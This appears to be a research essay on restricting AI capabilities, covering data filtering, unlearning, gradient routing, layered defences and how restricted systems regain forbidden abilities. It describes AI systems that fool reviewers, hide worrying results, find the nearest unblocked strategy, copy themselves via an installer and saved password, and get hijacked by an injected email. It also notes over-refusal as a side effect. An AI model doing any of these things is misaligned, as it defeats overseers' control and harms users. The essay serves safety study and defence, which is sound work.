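Even if developers remove some harmful knowledge from a large model, the model may recreate it by combining basic concepts and reasoning steps that they left in place. Siddiqui and colleagues call this problem compositional generalization. The model might rebuild the knowledge from harmless facts in a user's prompt.

Filtering the training data can't fully prevent this, because the dangerous text may not exist until the model writes it. Siddiqui and colleagues think the best protection against such output is controls around the finished system, such as filters on its answers. But these controls are switched restrictions. A company that removed a capability to avoid relying on filters might still need them to stop the model from recreating it.

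Siddiqui and colleagues also consider the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model may be too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to remove the hazardous parts without damaging its general reasoning. They reply that imperfect removal is still worthwhile if recovering the capability would take more time and money than most realistic attackers have.

This is a good reply when the danger is people misusing the model, but it is weaker when the danger is the model itself. Recovering the capability then mainly takes reasoning by the model, which will tend to require less effort as models get better at reasoning.

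An AI can reinvent a general method more easily than it can recover a specific fact. If it has never read the result of a particular experiment, it may be unable to deduce that result, however clever it is. But an AI that can prove theorems and write programs could probably rediscover a sorting algorithm that its makers had deleted from its training data. This difference may partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filtering worked as well as it did, since they tested specialised knowledge of biological threats. A restriction on a skill such as persuasion is much harder to maintain, because the system meets evidence about people almost everywhere and can reason from it.

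### Models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI discuss whether to build AI without models of people. Much safety research tries to teach an AI what people want by using their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that researchers also develop practical ways to build safe AI that doesn't model people.

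Their main reason is that people need to check an AI's work independently. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its public transport, and the AI produces a reasonable-looking plan with supporting arguments and figures. If the AI knows only about transport, the plan probably looks good because it is good, but if the AI also knows what impresses planners, the plan may look good because the AI has learned how to impress them.

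Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80 of every 100 plans are good and the planners approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the planners, they might approve only 10 percent of the bad plans, and about 97 percent of approved plans would be good. If the AI has learned what the planners like, they might approve 90 percent of the bad plans too. Then 80 percent of approved plans would be good, which is no better than choosing a plan without any review.

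Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams instead of the subject. The student's mark is then a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

Leaving out human models doesn't completely solve the problem. If the planners reject a strange design and engineers adjust the AI until its designs pass, the adjustments may still favour designs that fool the planners. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when engineers revise the AI, whereas an AI with a model of its reviewers can use it every time it designs something.

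The other benefits concern mistakes and side effects:

- A programming error does more harm if the AI knows what people care about. If the programmers accidentally reverse its goal, an AI that knows about puzzles might fail at puzzles, while one that knows human preferences might work against them.
- An AI that can predict people is already close to being able to manipulate them. It could work out which mistakes its operators would make, or what they would overlook.
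- If an AI cares about human values, someone else might threaten those values to make it do what they want.
- A detailed model of a person raises the problem of mindcrime.
- People pursue goals, so an AI that models them may be more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this increase in risk is small.

The drawbacks are also large. As with a behaviorist AI, humans would have to turn every vague wish into an exact problem, and an exact description usually omits something they care about. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to do some jobs, and a system that does this is likely to pick up information about human preferences.

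It isn't obvious how much good an AI without human models could do. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine one that is superb at proving theorems or manufacturing things atom by atom. People would still have to decide how to use it, and giving more power to a few people, or even to everyone, doesn't guarantee a good future.

Models of humans are also difficult to keep out of an AI. Public transport is for people, so a description of a transport task contains information about them. Even an abstract puzzle may reveal something about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to learn about humans than one trained on human text and video. But the laboratory assistant couldn't learn medicine that way, because it has to read papers humans wrote.

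Keeping an AI from learning about people is also harder if they want to supervise how it reasons. If they judged a physics system only by whether its predictions were correct, it would learn little about them, but it might reach those predictions in ways that nobody understands. If they also rewarded reasoning that they found sensible, it would learn more about how they think. Supervising the reasoning of an AI that writes advertisements would add much less to what it learns about people, because it needs to know about them anyway.

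A complete ban on a capability may be easier to check than a partial one. If a chemistry system is banned from modeling its reviewer, an inspector who finds a detailed model of the reviewer inside it knows that something is wrong. If the system is allowed to model the reviewer, the inspector has to work out whether it is using the model to understand the reviewer or to deceive her.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model humans very well or not model them at all, depending on whether doing so is a good idea, and they recommend deciding early. The behaviorist design, which would allow crude models of people, doesn't fit this advice well. An assistant with a crude model could misunderstand the chemist's request and still know enough about her to make a bad experiment look attractive. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, and they mainly wanted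 more research on systems without human models because so few people were working on it.

### The pressure to restore a missing function

A system that can rebuild an ability might never do so. It is more likely to rebuild one that would help with its task, as better thinking would with almost any task.

The pressure can arise in several parts of the same system. In the laboratory assistant, the literature search would do better with more memory. The experiment planner would do better if it could predict which experiments the reviewer will approve, and the equipment scheduler would benefit from information about when the staff go home. Removing the planner's incentive to model people would leave the scheduler's in place. This is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that designers would have to avert such incentives "all over the place".

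Penalizing a harmful act doesn't remove an AI's incentive for it. Arbital's *Instrumental pressure* describes an AI that makes paperclips and would gain 1,000 units of value by taking a person apart for materials. Its programmers add a penalty of 1,000,000 for killing anyone. The total is now −999,000, so the AI leaves the person alone, but the gain of 1,000 still counts. If the AI finds a way to turn people into paperclips without killing them, the penalty no longer applies, and the AI may choose that method even if it yields only 900 paperclips.

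This is the pattern described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, like the laboratory assistant's switch from persuading its reviewer to leaving out worrying results.

The same can happen with a missing ability. Suppose the makers prevent the assistant from modelling psychology. The assistant still has a record of which experiments the reviewer approved, and it can use ordinary statistics to find which words appear in successful proposals. The resulting table contains no psychology, but it still helps the assistant predict what the reviewer will approve. If the makers delete the words, the assistant might instead learn that proposals pass more often late on a Friday.

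This argument has three conditions, according to *Nearest unblocked strategy*:

- The AI must be searching for something that meets a goal, so that blocking one answer leads it to look for another.
- The options must be too numerous and varied for the makers to list. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition. If programmers forbid an AI to play in the centre, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them has the same strategic role.
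- The AI must lack a complete definition of what people value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep correcting its idea of a good result.

A drug-research assistant that plans for approval probably meets all three. The article's example of a misleadingly simple category is "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules whose boundary is extremely complicated. An AI that sees a few examples of what its makers dislike won't necessarily learn where the rest of the boundary lies.

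Some real-world evidence supports the pattern. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, companies often adopt the closest legal substitute. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites a computer example, Lenat's early self-improving program Eurisko. Eurisko designed strategies for a naval war game, and several times, when a rule change blocked its strategy, it found a similar one that was still allowed. A program competing in a game is supposed to do this, so the example shows how the search works but is weak evidence of how often a restricted AI would do it.

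That post discusses whether an AI could learn from enough examples of such corrections to predict the others people would want. For example, it might infer from corrections on other subjects that it shouldn't imprison small children. It might also learn to manipulate whoever makes the corrections.

Arbital's proposed remedy is to list what the AI may do instead of what it may not. For example, the assistant could rank molecules using only a fixed set of chemical measurements, with no access to the record of approvals. This would block the table of words and the Friday proposals without anyone having to anticipate them. But the assistant couldn't use a new measurement until somebody approved it, and new ideas are much of what people want from a research system.

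Another possibility is to choose what the assistant thinks about without using the search. A simple rule might select its next question and never select one about getting round a restriction. The system would assign no value to finding a way round, so there might be no pressure to find one. According to Arbital, however, similar pressures can still arise in systems that don't explicitly choose actions by their consequences.

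Ideally, one general method would prevent all such pressures. The article *avert instrumental pressure* suggests starting with the shutdown problem by making an AI indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down. It offers the hope that, if this worked, researchers could extend the method to make an AI equally indifferent to whether it regained a missing ability.

The pressure may also be weaker in practice than in theory. A model trained mainly to write software might recognise that more computing power would help, yet still think only about the software because training reinforced that. The argument applies most strongly to systems that search widely for whatever works.

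### Evidence from small networks

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether neural networks can learn a narrow skill without broad training, and whether researchers can separate one skill from another after training.

For the first question, they invented a task using strings of zeros and ones. Each string had 64 ordinary bits and four control bits, and each control bit corresponded to its own group of four ordinary bits. If one control bit was on, the network had to determine whether that bit's group contained an odd or even number of ones. If all four were on, it had to do the same for the 16 bits in the four groups combined.

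Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The combined task is very hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than guessing. A network that has learned the simple tasks can compute whether each group is odd or even and then combine the four answers. Networks with two layers of internal units, which could do this in two stages, learned much faster than networks with one layer. Of the 40 one-layer networks, 19 succeeded.

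This suggests that developers who want a narrow expert may sometimes have to train a broader system first. That would undermine a restriction only if the system had to learn the forbidden ability in order to learn the permitted ones. Chemistry probably doesn't depend on persuasion the way the combined task depends on the simple ones. Michaud and colleagues also call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars, unlike language models, don't have to learn from a vast collection of text.

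For the second question, they trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and one combined task. They then tried to keep one family's combined task and remove the other's by deleting the units that mattered least to the task they were keeping. Even after they had deleted as many units as they could, a little more training often restored some of the unwanted skill. The two skills shared parts of the network, but the amount of sharing varied between training runs, and in some runs the deletion worked.

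Michaud and colleagues had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero unless they were useful, and then deleted units as before. They could not recover the unwanted skill, however many or few units they had deleted. In closure terms, the tasks were separate, but the original network had made the skills look inseparable. Developers may therefore be able to separate abilities that a network has mixed together, if they train it for that purpose.

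The results for a real language model were less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, into a Python programming specialist. They deleted the parts that seemed least important for Python and trained what was left on Python documents. Deleting parts at random worked about as well after this retraining, so if the model has a distinct set of parts for Python, their method didn't find it.

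The experiment didn't test whether the smaller model had lost its other skills, so it doesn't show how much unwanted ability remained. It also used a simple method of choosing what to delete, and a better method might find divisions that this one missed.

Cutting down the general model took much less data than training a specialist of the same size, either from scratch or to imitate a larger model. A company that already owns a general model would therefore save money by cutting it down. But it would then have to show that the specialist had lost the unwanted abilities, many of which a model trained only on Python documents would have had little chance to learn.

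### Common factors and uneven abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this shared part of the scores a general factor of intelligence, or *g*. Mateusz mentions it as a possible reason to expect a common core in AI too, although he isn't sure that human intelligence is a good guide.

Humans can also have one weak ability while the rest are intact. Dyslexia affects reading, dysgraphia affects writing and dyscalculia affects arithmetic, but none of them necessarily lowers a person's general intelligence. Mateusz wonders whether an AI could be designed with a similar gap. The comparison offers some hope that a skill can be left out, but it also suggests that a general intelligence may find ways round the gap, since people with dyslexia can often learn to read well with effort and help.

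Some AI systems have had odd gaps in their abilities. In early 2025, OpenAI's research agent Deep Research could not add four-digit numbers, although the company's GPT-4o could do so easily. Mateusz suggests that models of a given size may have to trade skill in one field for skill in another. He also asks whether o1's weakness outside mathematics and coding came from forgetting earlier training, in which case better training might remove it.

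To find out whether an ability can be left out of a general system, researchers have to remove it and see what happens to the others. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they filtered out material on biological threats and found no noticeable damage to general performance. Comparing models' scores can't settle the question, whether the scores are similar across abilities or uneven. If the models that are best at chemistry are also the best at persuasion, the two abilities might depend on each other, or the richest companies might train their models on more of everything, and either would produce the same correlation.

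Uneven abilities have the opposite weakness as evidence. They show that a model can be strong in one field and weak in another, which supports separability. But perhaps nobody has tried to improve the model in the weak field, and a gap in *K* doesn't imply a gap in cl(*K*).

Michaud and colleagues think that whether a capability can be left out depends on what makes current models general. If a model has learned a huge number of separate mechanisms, each suited to a particular task, engineers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they want into a smaller system and leave out the rest. But if most of a model's intelligence comes from a single general algorithm, it could be hard to build narrow systems as strong as general ones. Developers might still withhold facts from a system that uses such an algorithm, but they would have much more trouble withholding a skill that the algorithm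 could derive.

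## What happens when a limit is trained into a language model

Language models allow a fairly direct test of whether developers can withhold knowledge, because most of a model's knowledge comes from text that its developers chose. The model acquires most of it in pretraining, the first stage of training, as it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it follows instructions and behaves well. They can impose a limit at either stage. Limits imposed in post-training are much cheaper, but they mostly hide the capability rather than remove it.

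### Limits added after pretraining

In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to imitate the refusals. They may also train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then reward the first model for giving those answers. Neither method trains the model to forget what it knows, because a model that knows how to make a nerve agent and declines to explain gets the same reward as one that never knew. The model can also start refusing harmless questions, which Siddiqui and colleagues list as a common side effect.

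Unlearning is supposed to act on the knowledge itself. A standard method called RMU pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes text on the forbidden subject, and is designed to leave the activity unchanged on other text. Another method, circuit breaking, also scrambles how the model processes the forbidden subject. Both can do well in ordinary tests. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test of biothreat knowledge, models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than models that had never been trained on the relevant documents.

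O'Brien and colleagues also trained both kinds of model a little more on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biothreat knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles couldn't have taught the models about biological threats, so the knowledge must still have been there after circuit breaking.

Rathi and Radford saw something similar with RMU. Immediately after unlearning, their model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of their filtered models. It regained most of the lost ability within a few steps of further training, while the filtered models improved gradually. A test before that further training would therefore have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

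In a 2023 passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Jain and colleagues proposed an explanation. They think further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and barely changes the capabilities themselves. A wrapper takes little training to learn and about as little to undo.

### Filtering tokens

Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the forbidden material out of pretraining. The simplest way is to discard whole documents, but the material is often scattered through documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from scraps of it in a few of its English training documents.

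Medical text is also spread across many documents. About 77 percent of the documents in Rathi and Radford's training data contained at least one medical token. Their document filter marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. The filter therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and missed many medical sentences in other documents.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the subject the model should forget. The subjects it should retain included biology, a demanding test because it is close to medicine. They had to draw the boundary by hand, and they counted symptoms, treatments and virology as medicine but not psychology, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

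To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a language model whose internal activity other researchers had already sorted into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. About 600 features were medical. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. This method was too slow for the entire training set, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can mean an infection or a computer program.

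They tried two ways of using the labels:

- With loss masking, the model can read medical tokens, but training never rewards it for predicting them.
- With token removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "She took ibuprofen and her headache went away." Loss masking leaves "ibuprofen" in the input while the model learns to predict the rest of the sentence, so the model may still learn what the word means. Token removal prevents this but leaves a gap in the sentence the model trains on.

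Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable loss across the subjects the filtering was meant to preserve as a whole, although token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

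The filtered models could still write fluent sentences about medicine. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal wrote that a cold involves a lack of heat. A model trained with loss masking wrote that bullying and social media cause botulism. Another AI model graded the answers and marked those from the token-filtered models correct only about a tenth as often as those from the unfiltered model.

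A developer wouldn't want to sell a product that gives medical advice like this, so they would also want the filtered model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it could recognise medical questions despite its filtered training because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. However, filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't rely on them to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

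### The compute slowdown

Exam scores are a crude measure of ignorance, because a model can't do much worse than chance. Document filtering also brought scores on both medical exams close to chance, though it was much less thorough. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured how much each filter slows learning, using loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text.

Let *C* be the computation used to train a filtered model, and let *B* be the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The compute slowdown is

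slowdown = *C*/*B*.

To find *B*, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each model's loss against the computation used to train it. Token removal slowed the largest model by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

Rathi and Radford increased the number of parameters and the amount of text roughly in step, so the computation grew with about the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent would be an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

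The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how inefficiently a filtered model learns medicine during pretraining, so it doesn't mean the restriction is 7,000 times as hard to undo afterwards. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models further on medical text, the one with token removal needed about 13 times as much text as the one with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model with loss masking needed about three times as much as the one with RMU, and the model with document filtering needed about 1.5 times as much.

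The slowdown can also suggest how long it would take for growth in computing power to cancel out the filter. Suppose a developer trains each year's model with five times as much computation as the last, and the slowdown stays at 7,000. Its filtered models will know as much medicine as today's unfiltered one after *t* years, where

5<sup>*t*</sup> = 7,000, so *t* = ln 7,000 / ln 5 ≈ 5.5 years.

For document filtering, with a slowdown of 30, the answer is only about 2.1 years.

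However, the slowdown in the study grew with the size of the model, which would make the wait longer. If the slowdown rose tenfold whenever computation rose a hundredfold, for example, the wait would double to 11 years. If it rose as fast as computation did, the filtered models would never catch up.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in 2026 in language models with up to 5 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows whether the trend continues in the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that it might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a lot from a few examples that slipped past the filter.

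The filter also has to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter filter can make up for poor labels, but it discards more useful text. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to do the labelling.

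The filter has to be in place from the start of training. Switching it on 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### Deep Ignorance and the cost of undoing a filter

The Deep Ignorance experiment applied document filtering to larger models than Rathi and Radford's. Besides the strict keyword filter, O'Brien and colleagues tried a gentler version for the last part of pretraining, in which a classifier checked each document the keywords had flagged and put back the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

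The standard test of biothreat knowledge offers four possible answers to each question, and someone who always chose the longest would get 46 percent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because a model that was good at taking tests might otherwise have looked as though it knew biology.

The filtered models' main weakness was that they could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. Circuit breaking helped with this. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both safeguards often failed to answer questions about biological threats even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering, in turn, resists the further training that undoes circuit breaking. Each safeguard therefore makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, but not when an attacker both supplies the missing facts and trains the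 model further.

O'Brien and colleagues also had an AI rewrite the forbidden documents with false information, then mixed the results into the training data. They hoped a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one, but this didn't work. Training filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The team suspects the models learned enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

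A filter can be ten times as hard to undo as other safeguards and still be weak, because the others are very easy to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter with less than $100 of computing time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, both of which may be much harder to get than $100.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sentences. They removed viral proteins from the training data, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the unfiltered models grew, their predictions improved for both viral and other proteins. As the filtered models grew, they improved about 99 percent as much on the other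 proteins, but only about 36 percent as much on the viral ones, with a wide margin of error.

Retroviruses accounted for most of this average loss in ability, and for some other families of viruses the filter made almost no difference. A developer who looked only at the average might think the restriction covered every virus.

Further training restored almost all of the missing performance, at a cost that rose with the size of the model but was only about $80 for the largest. Filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models but left them able to learn it, which is consistent with Drexler's distinction between learning and competence. This is a serious weakness for a model that anyone can download, but it matters less when the parameters stay on the company's own computers, where outsiders can't retrain them freely.

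### Keeping knowledge in removable parameters

Michaud and colleagues had trouble cutting an unwanted skill out of a finished network because it shared parts with the skill they wanted to keep. Gradient routing is meant to prevent this mixing during training. Developers reserve a few parameters for the forbidden subject, train the network to store what it learns about that subject there, and delete those parameters after training.

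Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. Training normally improves a model by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect its predictions, then changing them all. Their method changes only some of the parameters, depending on the text:

1. If a label marks the text as forbidden, training changes only the reserved parameters.
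2. If the text is clearly harmless, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. If nobody is sure, training changes everything as usual.
4. After training, developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Gradient routing handles forbidden text that the labels miss better than filtering does. An ordinary filter lets this text into the training data, and the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved parameters have already begun to specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the subject also mainly affected those parameters, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned from it.

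They measured this by trying to remove the Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test, they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

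Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one with only biology articles removed and the other with medicine, chemistry and environmental science removed as well. For any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered model did. But it learned general knowledge about 6 percent more slowly.

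The method made the knowledge no harder to restore than the stricter filter did. Both models took seven times as much retraining as one with RMU. The evidence also comes from very small models, which Shilov and colleagues judged only by how well they predicted text. The researchers expect their models to share filtered models' weakness when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

A company that uses gradient routing gets two models from one training run. It could offer the full model to vaccine researchers, and it makes a restricted model for everybody else by deleting the reserved parameters. Keeping the restriction costs the company much less this way, because it can still sell the missing knowledge to customers it trusts.

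Keeping a full model also makes the restriction less permanent. The public's copy may really lack the capability, but the company can release the full model whenever it likes, and a thief might steal it. For the company, this is close to a restriction it can switch off. To make the restriction more permanent, the company would have to delete the full model and lose the customers who were paying for it.

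### Dual-use knowledge

Vaccine researchers need the full model because virology is dual-use. Someone who understands how a virus infects cells may be able to block the infection or make it worse, and a filter that removes virology takes away both abilities.

Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right in such cases because developers care about what people do with the knowledge, but a filter can only act on the knowledge itself. Filtering is even harder for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit skills like offensive hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones like computer security, and whether a dangerous ability might emerge from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. The second question is the problem of compositional generalization again.

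A filtered model can still learn from its prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of this. A company could keep the dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The drug-research assistant could then look up a dangerous virus for an approved project without having learned about it in training. The company would have to guard the database, but that may be easier than guarding a model that has learned its contents.

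The drug-research assistant must also lack the ability to persuade, and the evidence that filtering can achieve this is much weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A classifier can learn to spot medical writing by its vocabulary. But sermons, job applications and letters asking a landlord for repairs all teach a model something about persuasion, and they share hardly any distinctive words. A filter strict enough to catch them all would remove a large part of everything people have written.

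Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem even for medicine. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, whereas ideally they would remove the text that improves the model's medical ability. The two mostly overlap in medicine, but they may barely overlap for a skill like persuasion.

### Why absence is hard to certify

Suppose testers try 300 prompts, chosen at random from all the prompts an attacker might use, and none draws out the forbidden capability. The testers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such prompts would succeed, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. An attacker who tries 1,000 prompts might still succeed nearly ten times. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 prompts would succeed, the testers would need to try about 300,000 and have them all fail.

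Attackers deliberately look for whatever the testers overlooked, and they may retrain the model or interfere with its internal activity. Testers can't know how many attacks have yet to be invented.

Tests can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by disturbing the models' internal activity, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. The same attack failed when the models had to judge each answer separately. The researchers think the attack may have taught the models to guess better.

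The best evidence that a model no longer has some knowledge comes from comparing it with a model that never saw the material. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model that had unlearned biology with RMU regained it after 50 steps of further training, while models that had never read the biology articles needed at least 325. A model that recovers much faster than these has probably kept some of the knowledge. But the comparison requires training a second model from scratch on filtered data, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, and a company that could afford it might as well use the filtered model.

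Researchers could also look for the missing knowledge inside the network, but they don't yet understand networks well enough to be sure of finding it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

### Capability control in layers

Because every method has gaps, Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine several. They divide capability control into three layers:

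| Layer | What developers do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | They filter the training text, select it carefully or write new text. | The filter misses relevant text, or the model works out what is missing from what is left. |
| **Learning** | They train the model to refuse, or to unlearn a subject. | The capability often survives, and further training brings it back. |
| **System** | They check the finished model's inputs, outputs and actions. | The checks make mistakes, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model can remove them. |

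The system layer doesn't change the model's capabilities, but it can offer firmer guarantees about what the model does with them. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and make payments from her bank account. A stranger sends her an email with hidden instructions to transfer money. Ordinary code could label the email as untrusted and block any payment it might have influenced, even if the model requested it. This requires reliable labels and a way to trace what influenced the model's request. Siddiqui and colleagues say this tracing can take more computation than producing the answer.

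Some researchers argue that even a fully aligned model needs a fixed limit as a backstop, because people can still fool it about the context of a request. This is their reply to the objection that such a model wouldn't need a limit because it would never use a harmful capability.

Siddiqui and colleagues' second reason is performance. Aligning a model often makes it somewhat worse at other tasks, and they suspect that most of this damage comes from restricting capabilities during the same training. They point to models that refuse harmless requests. If they are right, moving some of the restrictions into the training data or the surrounding software would make the model more useful. But this is a conjecture, because companies usually do both kinds of training together, so it is hard to tell which causes the damage.

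The filtering experiments are evidence against the earlier objection that removal is futile because the knowledge in a large model is too interconnected. Knowledge of medicine and biological threats was fairly separable from everything else, at least in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But these subjects have distinctive vocabularies, so the experiments are only weak evidence about general skills.

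Siddiqui and colleagues reply that imperfect removal still deters most attackers by raising the cost. That reply looks weaker now that others have estimated the cost at $80 or $100, which will deter hardly anyone who has the right data and knows how to use it. The deterrent has to come mainly from the scarcity of the data and the skill, or from keeping the model's parameters private.

A company that runs the drug-research assistant on its own computers can use all three layers. If it publishes the model's parameters, users can delete the system layer and train away most of the learning layer. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open models.

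## How a restricted system's outputs can loosen its restriction

A restricted AI still writes programs, notes and reports, and some of them stay in use after it has finished. It might build something that does the thinking it can't do itself. Arbital's article on KANSI systems compares this to people building calculators because they couldn't rewire their brains for arithmetic.

A restricted AI could loosen its limits without wanting to escape them. It would only need the ability to make things and a task that the missing function would help with. Suppose the laboratory assistant has to work out every dose in words, one digit at a time. If it can write programs, a ten-line program that does the sums is an obvious improvement. Its makers could give it an approved calculator, which would leave it little reason to build its own, but they can't do this when the missing function is the one they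 want to forbid.

A restricted AI's outputs could loosen its restriction in two ways. They could help people do what they already understand, as a calculator does mainly by making arithmetic faster and more accurate. They could also show people things they could never have worked out by thinking, as a microscope does.

### Adding the surroundings to the set model

The earlier illustration with sets treated the AI as if it worked alone. *K* was the set of capabilities it started with, *f* was the forbidden one, and the closure, cl, contained everything it could reach by combining what it had. Now let *E*(*t*) be what the world supplies to the system at time *t*, such as tools, texts, equipment and passwords. The limit holds at time *t* only if

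*f* is not in cl((*K*∖{*f*}) ∪ *E*(*t*)),

where ∪ means "together with". The makers can no longer check the restriction once and leave it, because *E*(*t*) changes, and the system's own outputs help to change it.

Suppose the makers have kept the laboratory assistant's programming skills too weak for it to copy itself to other machines. It could still do so if it had a program that installs software on any computer and a password for the laboratory's network.

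| Month | What the surroundings supply | Can the assistant copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pipetting robot and a database of papers | No |
| 4 | The same, plus an installer that a technician wrote on the assistant's advice, to run its analyses on more computers | No |
| 7 | The same, plus a network password that a colleague saved in the shared notebook | Yes |

The assistant's own abilities were the same in month 7 as in month 1. Neither addition was enough by itself, and a test in month 4 would have found nothing wrong.

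Staff can reverse the change by deleting the installer or moving the password. The assistant's advice may also have mattered less than it seems. If a software company had released a similar installer in month 5, the laboratory would probably have ended up in the same position anyway. To judge how far an output loosened a restriction, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without that output.

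The assistant can add to *E*(*t*) by writing tools and notes, or by bringing in text. It can also make forecasts that people act on, or produce results that help people build a less restricted system.

### Tools and notes

Some recent AI agents write their own tools because their developers ask them to. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a programming agent that starts with little more than a command line. After each step, the model receives a prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. For one problem involving library catalogue records in a specialised format, the agent wrote a program that displayed them as readable text.

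On 50 problems from a standard programming test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62 percent without making tools and 76 percent when it could make them. On the full set of 500 problems, the gain was smaller, from 70.6 to 75.4 percent. A much weaker model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44 to 14 percent on the 50 problems because it failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

These tools are like calculators. The AI could write them only because it already had the necessary skill, so in the set model they were in its closure from the start. But a limit that leaves programming in place is weaker than it looks, because the AI can acquire any function it can program.

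A tool that a system makes matters more if the system keeps it for later problems. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses its tools within a single problem, so the next problem usually starts with the original *E*(*t*).

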